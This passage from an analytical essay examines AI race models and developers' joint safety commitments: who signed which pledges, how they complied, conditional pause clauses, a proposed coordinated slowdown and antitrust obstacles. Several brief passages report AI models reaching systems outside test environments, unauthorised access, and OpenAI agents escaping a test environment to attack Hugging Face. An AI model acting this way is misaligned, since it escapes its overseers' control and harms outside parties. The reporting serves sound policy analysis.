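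The data did not support the researchers' main preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60 percent, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For a player who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect of a lead was slightly in the opposite direction.

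The opponent's behaviour was a stronger predictor. At equal positions, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round by about 80 percent. All the players started level, and a player fell behind only because of the choices the two had made, so the experiment measures the effect of falling behind during the race. A company that starts with a tenth of its rival's computing power may react differently.

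### Why the models disagree about the laggard

| Model or experiment | Who cuts safety or keeps racing | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, public information | The leader, more so as the gap narrows | The highest score always wins |
| Armstrong and colleagues, private information | Weaker teams cut more, but lose | Teams know only their own capability |
| Stafford and colleagues | The laggard, if enmity is high and its technology works well, sometimes followed by the leader | Either side can win, and waiting makes deployment safer |
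| Roussel and colleagues | The laggard, over a wider range of costs than the leader | Racing improves the odds against a rival that pauses |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The laggard races, but the leader determines the danger | Risk depends on the most advanced system |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Players who have fallen behind, on weak evidence | Each player bears its own risk |

The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about two things. The first is whether the laggard can win the race by cutting safety. If it can't, it has little reason to cut safety, and the leader's choices determine how dangerous the race is. The second is whether a less advanced system can cause a disaster. If it can, a careless laggard endangers everyone, but if only the most advanced system can, the laggard's haste to catch up is fairly harmless. Developers may disagree about both, and a laggard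 has an interest in claiming that its own systems are too weak to be dangerous.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have only two players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for many firms, which divide their resources between speed and safety. In that model, splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. Once there are enough firms, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise finds that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not deter two equal rivals from racing.

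According to the same article, if one firm credibly promises to go slower, its competitors should slow down too. In the invented example, the laggard instead breaks the pledge when the leader holds back. The results differ partly because the laggard in the example can only keep or break the pledge, while firms in the larger model can adjust their speed by degrees.

A third developer can also undo a pledge between two others. If it stays outside the pledge and gains from every month they lose, both have a stronger reason to leave, however much they trust each other. In an extension of their model, Stafford and colleagues find that two leaders and one laggard can sometimes be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the race used by Fernández Domingos and Han to larger groups and finds that language models play more extreme strategies than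 people, which is another reason not to treat language models as stand-ins for companies.

The example also leaves out investors. It assumes the laggard's chance of winning stays at 0.3 if it keeps the pledge, but a company that falls behind may find it harder to raise money, which would lower its chance while it waits. A leader with large revenues can survive a pause more easily. If so, the laggard is more tempted to break the pledge than the example's payoffs suggest.

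Regulators could remove the leader's gain from cheating with an expected fine of 5.75, but they would need one of 15.5 for the laggard. Fines set in proportion to revenue would be higher for the larger company, although the smaller one has more to gain from cheating.

In most of the models, every developer also has the same beliefs about the risk. In the example, the laggard would keep the pledge if it thought that breaking it would raise the risk of disaster to 43 percent instead of 12. If it thought there was no risk, it would expect to gain 20 by breaking the pledge. Two developers of equal size could disagree this much, and a safety pledge between them would then fail because they differed over policy, even though their power was equal.

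## Which AI developers have joined and kept shared safety commitments

AI companies have signed several joint safety commitments since 2023, but hardly any would make a company slow down. Small developers signed about as readily as large ones, and the best-known refusals came from some of the world's largest companies. The only loud objection from a small developer came in September 2026, when the leading companies began to discuss slowing down together.

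### What the companies signed

In July 2023 seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Also in July 2023, four of the original seven founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety research and accepts only companies that build frontier models.

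The commitments that sixteen companies made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are the most demanding as written. Each company promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own level, so it can keep the promise by choosing a lenient one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law, the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the law and show its compliance another way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

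On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some reports call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is the second half of its title (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company promises to run internal controls on its models, appoint a team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

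Six weeks later, ten companies and six governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The table lists ten developers by approximate value in autumn 2025, based on share prices or funding rounds reported around that time. Their values have changed since, but the largest and smallest differ so much that the grouping into large and small should hold.

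| Developer | Value, autumn 2025 | White House 2023 | Frontier Model Forum by 2024 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.5 trillion | Yes | No | Later | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | $3.8 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | $2.9 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | $2.3 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
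| Meta | $1.8 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | $500 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | $200 billion | No | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | $183 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | $14 billion | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | $7 billion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A company missing from a commitment did not necessarily refuse to join it. The French company Mistral was three months old at the time of the White House ceremony in July 2023, and Elon Musk had announced xAI (now part of SpaceX) only nine days earlier. The 2026 accord was an agreement between an American president and American executives, so its lack of foreign signatories is weak evidence of what foreign companies wanted.

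The EU code and the Paris Call are better evidence of willingness, because companies from several countries signed each. Four of the five smaller developers in the table signed the Paris Call, but only one of the five larger ones did. If weaker partners generally avoided commitments shared with stronger ones, the larger developers should have been more likely to sign than the smaller ones.

But ten companies are too few to establish the reverse pattern. If five of the ten had been picked at random to sign, at least four would have come from the smaller five about one time in ten. If Google had signed as well, the chance of at least four of the six signers coming from the smaller five would be about one in four. The companies also watch one another's decisions, so their choices are not independent. And with six commitments to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits a theory.

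Even counting who joined can be difficult. In December 2026 King Charles III launched ten "Dumfries House Principles" for AI at Buckingham Palace, one of which is that "technical power confers no right to govern". LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, citing the BBC. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), the companies helped to draft the principles and agreed to them, but none formally signed. Nobody has to report on whether the companies follow the principles, so whether they signed may not matter much in practice.

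### Why Meta refused and Mistral signed

Meta and Mistral both release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Mistral announced that it would sign the EU code, but Meta announced in the same month that it would not, saying that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act.

Mistral agreed to the code and Meta refused, yet Meta was worth more than 100 times as much, so fear of stronger partners would have been a more natural reason for Mistral to refuse. Both companies favour open models, so that preference can't explain the difference. Mistral also had reservations about the law. A week before it agreed to the code, its chief executive had joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years.

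Their customers may explain their decisions better than their size does. Mistral presents itself as Europe's own AI company and sells to European governments and businesses, which are likely to value a signature on a European code. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and already had several disputes with European regulators. This explanation is a guess about motives, but it fits the timing better than size does.

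xAI signed the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed the whole code but warned that it might slow AI development in Europe. Both complaints are about policy, so they count as political difference in the sense used for local governments, though the companies disagree with the regulator more than with the other signatories.

The companies split differently over the White House accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither signed. Their companies were each worth several times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so weakness is unlikely to explain why they didn't sign. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support.

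Meta refused a code that European officials had overseen, stayed out of a French declaration, and signed an accord that its own chief executive had reportedly written. Meta may have wanted control of the agenda, but it had also signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments, which it did not write. The accord does give Meta independence. It makes "every company … responsible for developing its own technology safely" and lets each signatory choose its own auditor.

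The United States took part in the Paris meeting but did not sign the declaration. Google and Meta did not sign either, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the government's decision, even if it influenced some American companies, did not determine what all of them did.

### How well the companies kept their word

Much of what companies do after signing a commitment is not public, so researchers who score compliance mostly score what companies disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the public record of all sixteen signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

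A zero there means a company had published nothing that earned points. It may still guard its weights well but not say how, because describing the defences could help a thief. The overall scores favour companies that publish a lot, which may be easier for large companies with policy departments than for small ones.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. The companies were to publish their safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. A month after the summit, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the sixteen original signatories. The six signatories not on the list included two small companies, Mistral and Inflection, and two very large ones, Samsung and IBM.

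The companies had also promised more than a published framework. xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered future models, said it would finish the document within three months, and published the final version in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information some weeks later. That summer, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Both companies were late, though Google was worth more than ten times as much as xAI.

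The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares developers more broadly. For the summer 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators of safety practice. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta a D each, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek an F each. The index covers safety practice in general, including matters on which no company had made a promise, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Among the five American companies, grades didn't rise with size, since Anthropic, the least valuable, came first and Meta, the second most valuable, came last. The two Chinese companies were also small, but their low grades may reflect different habits of disclosure, because the panel relied partly on what companies had published and on their answers to a survey.

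The 2026 accord is too recent to assess. It originally had no penalties or timeline. On 3 December, US administration officials met the six signatories and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for their controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet.

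Outsiders can check far more easily whether a company has hired an auditor than whether its controls work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access. The accord calls for companies to prevent such incidents, so their number in 2027 would be a better measure of compliance than the number of committees. But companies that monitor their models closely will discover more incidents and may therefore look less compliant.

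The accord creates no new legal duties, but breaking it may still have legal consequences. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) discusses how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, could act against a company that breaks a public promise. This gives signatories some protection against cheating by rivals, if the FTC learns of the breach and decides to pursue it.

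### Promises that depend on a company's rivals

Some companies make some of their safety commitments depend on their competitive position. Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the version that took effect that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

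Suppose two developers adopt this rule and both regard a year as a significant lead. If one is six months ahead, neither pauses, however poor their safeguards are. If one is two years ahead, only that one pauses. So the rule can lead a company to pause only when it is far ahead. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes full precautions once its lead is large enough.

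The rule also depends on how large the company thinks its lead is. Rivals keep unreleased models secret, so a developer that is 14 months ahead may believe it is only 10 months ahead and carry on. A cautious company and a self-interested one would both underestimate their lead, because both have reason to overestimate rivals' unreleased models.

Anthropic's earlier policy, as of October 2024, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, the same danger threshold without adequate protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements after confirming that the risks have changed and publicly announcing the decision.

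In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Developers rarely promise to give way when they are behind. But OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, and a company that is behind can usually find some fault in the leader to justify continuing to compete.

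These clauses are evidence that developers care about relative position when a commitment is burdensome, but they provide little evidence about whether a developer's size matters. Anthropic was worth about 6 percent as much as Google in autumn 2025, yet it could be ahead of Google in capability and therefore bound by its own rule.

The Seoul commitments, however, have no exception for companies without a lead, so a signatory that kept developing a model above the level of risk it had defined as intolerable would break them. It could avoid a breach by raising that level, which is another reason to doubt that signing constrains companies much.

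### The proposal to slow down together

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American body to test the most powerful models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Industry would fund the body, government would oversee it, and independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff it, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

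Later that month OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, partly because the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier".

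The law firm Holland & Knight summarises his proposal as three steps. First, each developer would give independent evaluators ongoing access to its systems and training, similar to an employee's. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For example, they might require a model that can break into computer systems at a certain rate to pass certain safety tests before its developer trains it further. They could also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. The final step would extend coordination to non-democratic governments, with inspections.

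Only the limits on development would slow anyone down. A company that admits embedded evaluators gives up some secrecy but doesn't fall behind its competitors. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for others. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the industry needed to pace the frontier and that his company would also admit independent evaluators. Musk endorsed the call the same day, and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct.

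The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI mildly supports the view that a leading partner can make cooperation easier, because one company went first at its own expense and another quickly followed. Evaluators who see inside both companies would also make a later agreement easier to check. However, neither company outweighs the rest of the industry, so this is leadership by example rather than the kind of dominance Olson or Pedersen had in mind. Making a promise on social media is also easier than letting the evaluators in.

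Other companies disagreed with a joint slowdown. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its models, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Huang called the warnings irresponsible and alarming, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He had also argued that each company is responsible for safety, though he told an interviewer days later that laboratories that cannot make their models safe should be shut.

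The opponents included both the most and the least valuable companies in the table, so size does not separate supporters from opponents. Position in the race separates them slightly better, since the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in favour and their companies would keep their places in an equal slowdown. Musk, who was also in favour, is an exception if xAI counts as behind those three. Nvidia fits the pattern badly because it mainly sells chips to all of these companies.

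The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that talks about Hassabis's idea started before Amodei's essay. Stan (2026) names the planned organisation in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

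Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump that summer to advise against such a body. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the companies had reached no consensus on standards. Stan relays reports that the idea for the accord came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson at a state dinner the following week.

The accord includes internal controls, audits and regular meetings to develop standards, but no limit on the pace of development. This helps explain why Amodei and Zuckerberg could both sign it two weeks after disagreeing about slowing down. A developer that is behind has no particular reason to refuse a pledge that leaves everyone's speed unchanged.

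### Who gets to write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, made the clearest complaint from a weaker developer. He accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that AI needed guardrails, and that the dispute was over who would write them and whose interests they would protect. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his objection to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies".

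Cohere is the smallest company in the table, and it had signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code. In November, two months after Gomez's complaint, it signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Fear of larger companies therefore did not stop it from making commitments with them. It objected to letting three larger companies set the terms. Similarly, the town in the fire-service example would accept a joint contract but object if the city alone wrote the budget.

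Gomez also has a commercial interest, like the local industries Desai describes, which warned against competition from India. Strict testing requirements could take up a larger share of Cohere's revenue than of Google's. His complaint could be both sincere and self-interested, and nothing Cohere has signed helps distinguish the two motives.

Hassabis's original design would have addressed part of the complaint by giving the government oversight and open-source developers a place on the staff. The new body leaves out the government, the only participant that could have overruled the three founders. Smaller companies' response to the new body will test fairly directly whether having a say in decisions makes them less reluctant to join, especially if its rules change after the first members sign.

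Smaller developers had a similar worry about the government's plans. In August 2026 the administration agreed with leading companies on a framework that lets developers voluntarily submit a new model for review up to 30 days before release, but it did not publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that very few companies attended the briefing where officials went over it.

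The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, and exempts open-weight models. Nolan describes two opposite readings of this exemption. Companies trying to catch up with open models would face fewer obstacles, but customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, which would help the leaders. A small company that had no part in writing the exemption can therefore see it as a threat.

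Some laws set explicit thresholds for exemptions of this kind. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must all publish certain information about their models and report serious incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a full safety framework.

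A company that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations and had $400 million in revenue would have to report incidents but not publish a framework. If its revenue grew to $600 million, it would have to do both. Such thresholds reduce the risk that safety rules will protect large companies from smaller competitors. They also leave out small companies whose models are dangerous, which matters if a less advanced system can cause a disaster. Researchers would struggle to compare how companies just above and just below a threshold behave, because so few companies train models of this size.

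Chinese developers are largely missing from the commitments in the table. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed in Seoul, and the United States placed it under export restrictions eight months later. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. These companies were evidently willing to make joint commitments, at least with partners under the same government.

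Among AI developers, political differences seem to matter more than size. Companies of very different value signed together in Washington and in China, while few commitments included developers from both countries. Amodei also proposes treating countries differently based on their politics, starting with coordination among democracies, leaving other governments until last, and preserving the American lead over China in the meantime. But the United States and China are also each other's main rivals in AI. Showing that politics keeps developers apart regardless of competition would require evidence from hostile countries that are less evenly matched.

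### Antitrust law, government pressure and profit

Antitrust law, rather than unwillingness, may explain why AI companies have not agreed to slow down together. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it has long barred competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal without examining their effects. If a court treated a joint slowdown this way, a good safety reason would probably not make it legal. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would carry much less legal risk.

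The companies' behaviour fits these rules rather well. Companies have promised embedded evaluators, internal controls and outside auditors, none of which requires them to agree on output. Limits on training require such an agreement, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need the government's support, perhaps including a waiver.

The legal risk became visible within about ten days of Amodei's essay, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business was by then called. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Executives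 who read about the suit would have had good reason to stop discussing the pace of development in public, whether or not they favored slowing it.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects statements from current and former enforcers, several of whom think existing antitrust law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concrete concern. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was more suspicious and said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The precedent officials mention, a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats, does not clearly cover an agreement about the pace of development or release dates.

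The companies also disagreed about the law. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought the three companies could talk about safety without a waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had nevertheless asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. If the government grants one and the leading companies sign an agreement but those behind them refuse, rivalry will look like the larger obstacle. If nearly all of them sign, antitrust law had probably held them back.

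Government pressure may explain many of the companies' signatures. A government or the EU backed each of the main commitments except the Frontier Model Forum, and these companies need permits, contracts and chips that governments can delay or withhold. If so, the state is the dominant partner, and companies of all sizes sign because refusing is awkward. The pressure has limits, since representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended a lunch at the White House but did not sign.

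Profit is harder to rule out as a motive, because almost every position suits the company that holds it. A slowdown would preserve the leading companies' advantage. Testing rules would burden small developers most, and rules about open weights would affect Meta and Mistral more than OpenAI. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer and would sell fewer if they all trained less. Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown, but he helped gather signatures for an accord that calls for his customers to hire auditors and doesn't stop them from buying chips.
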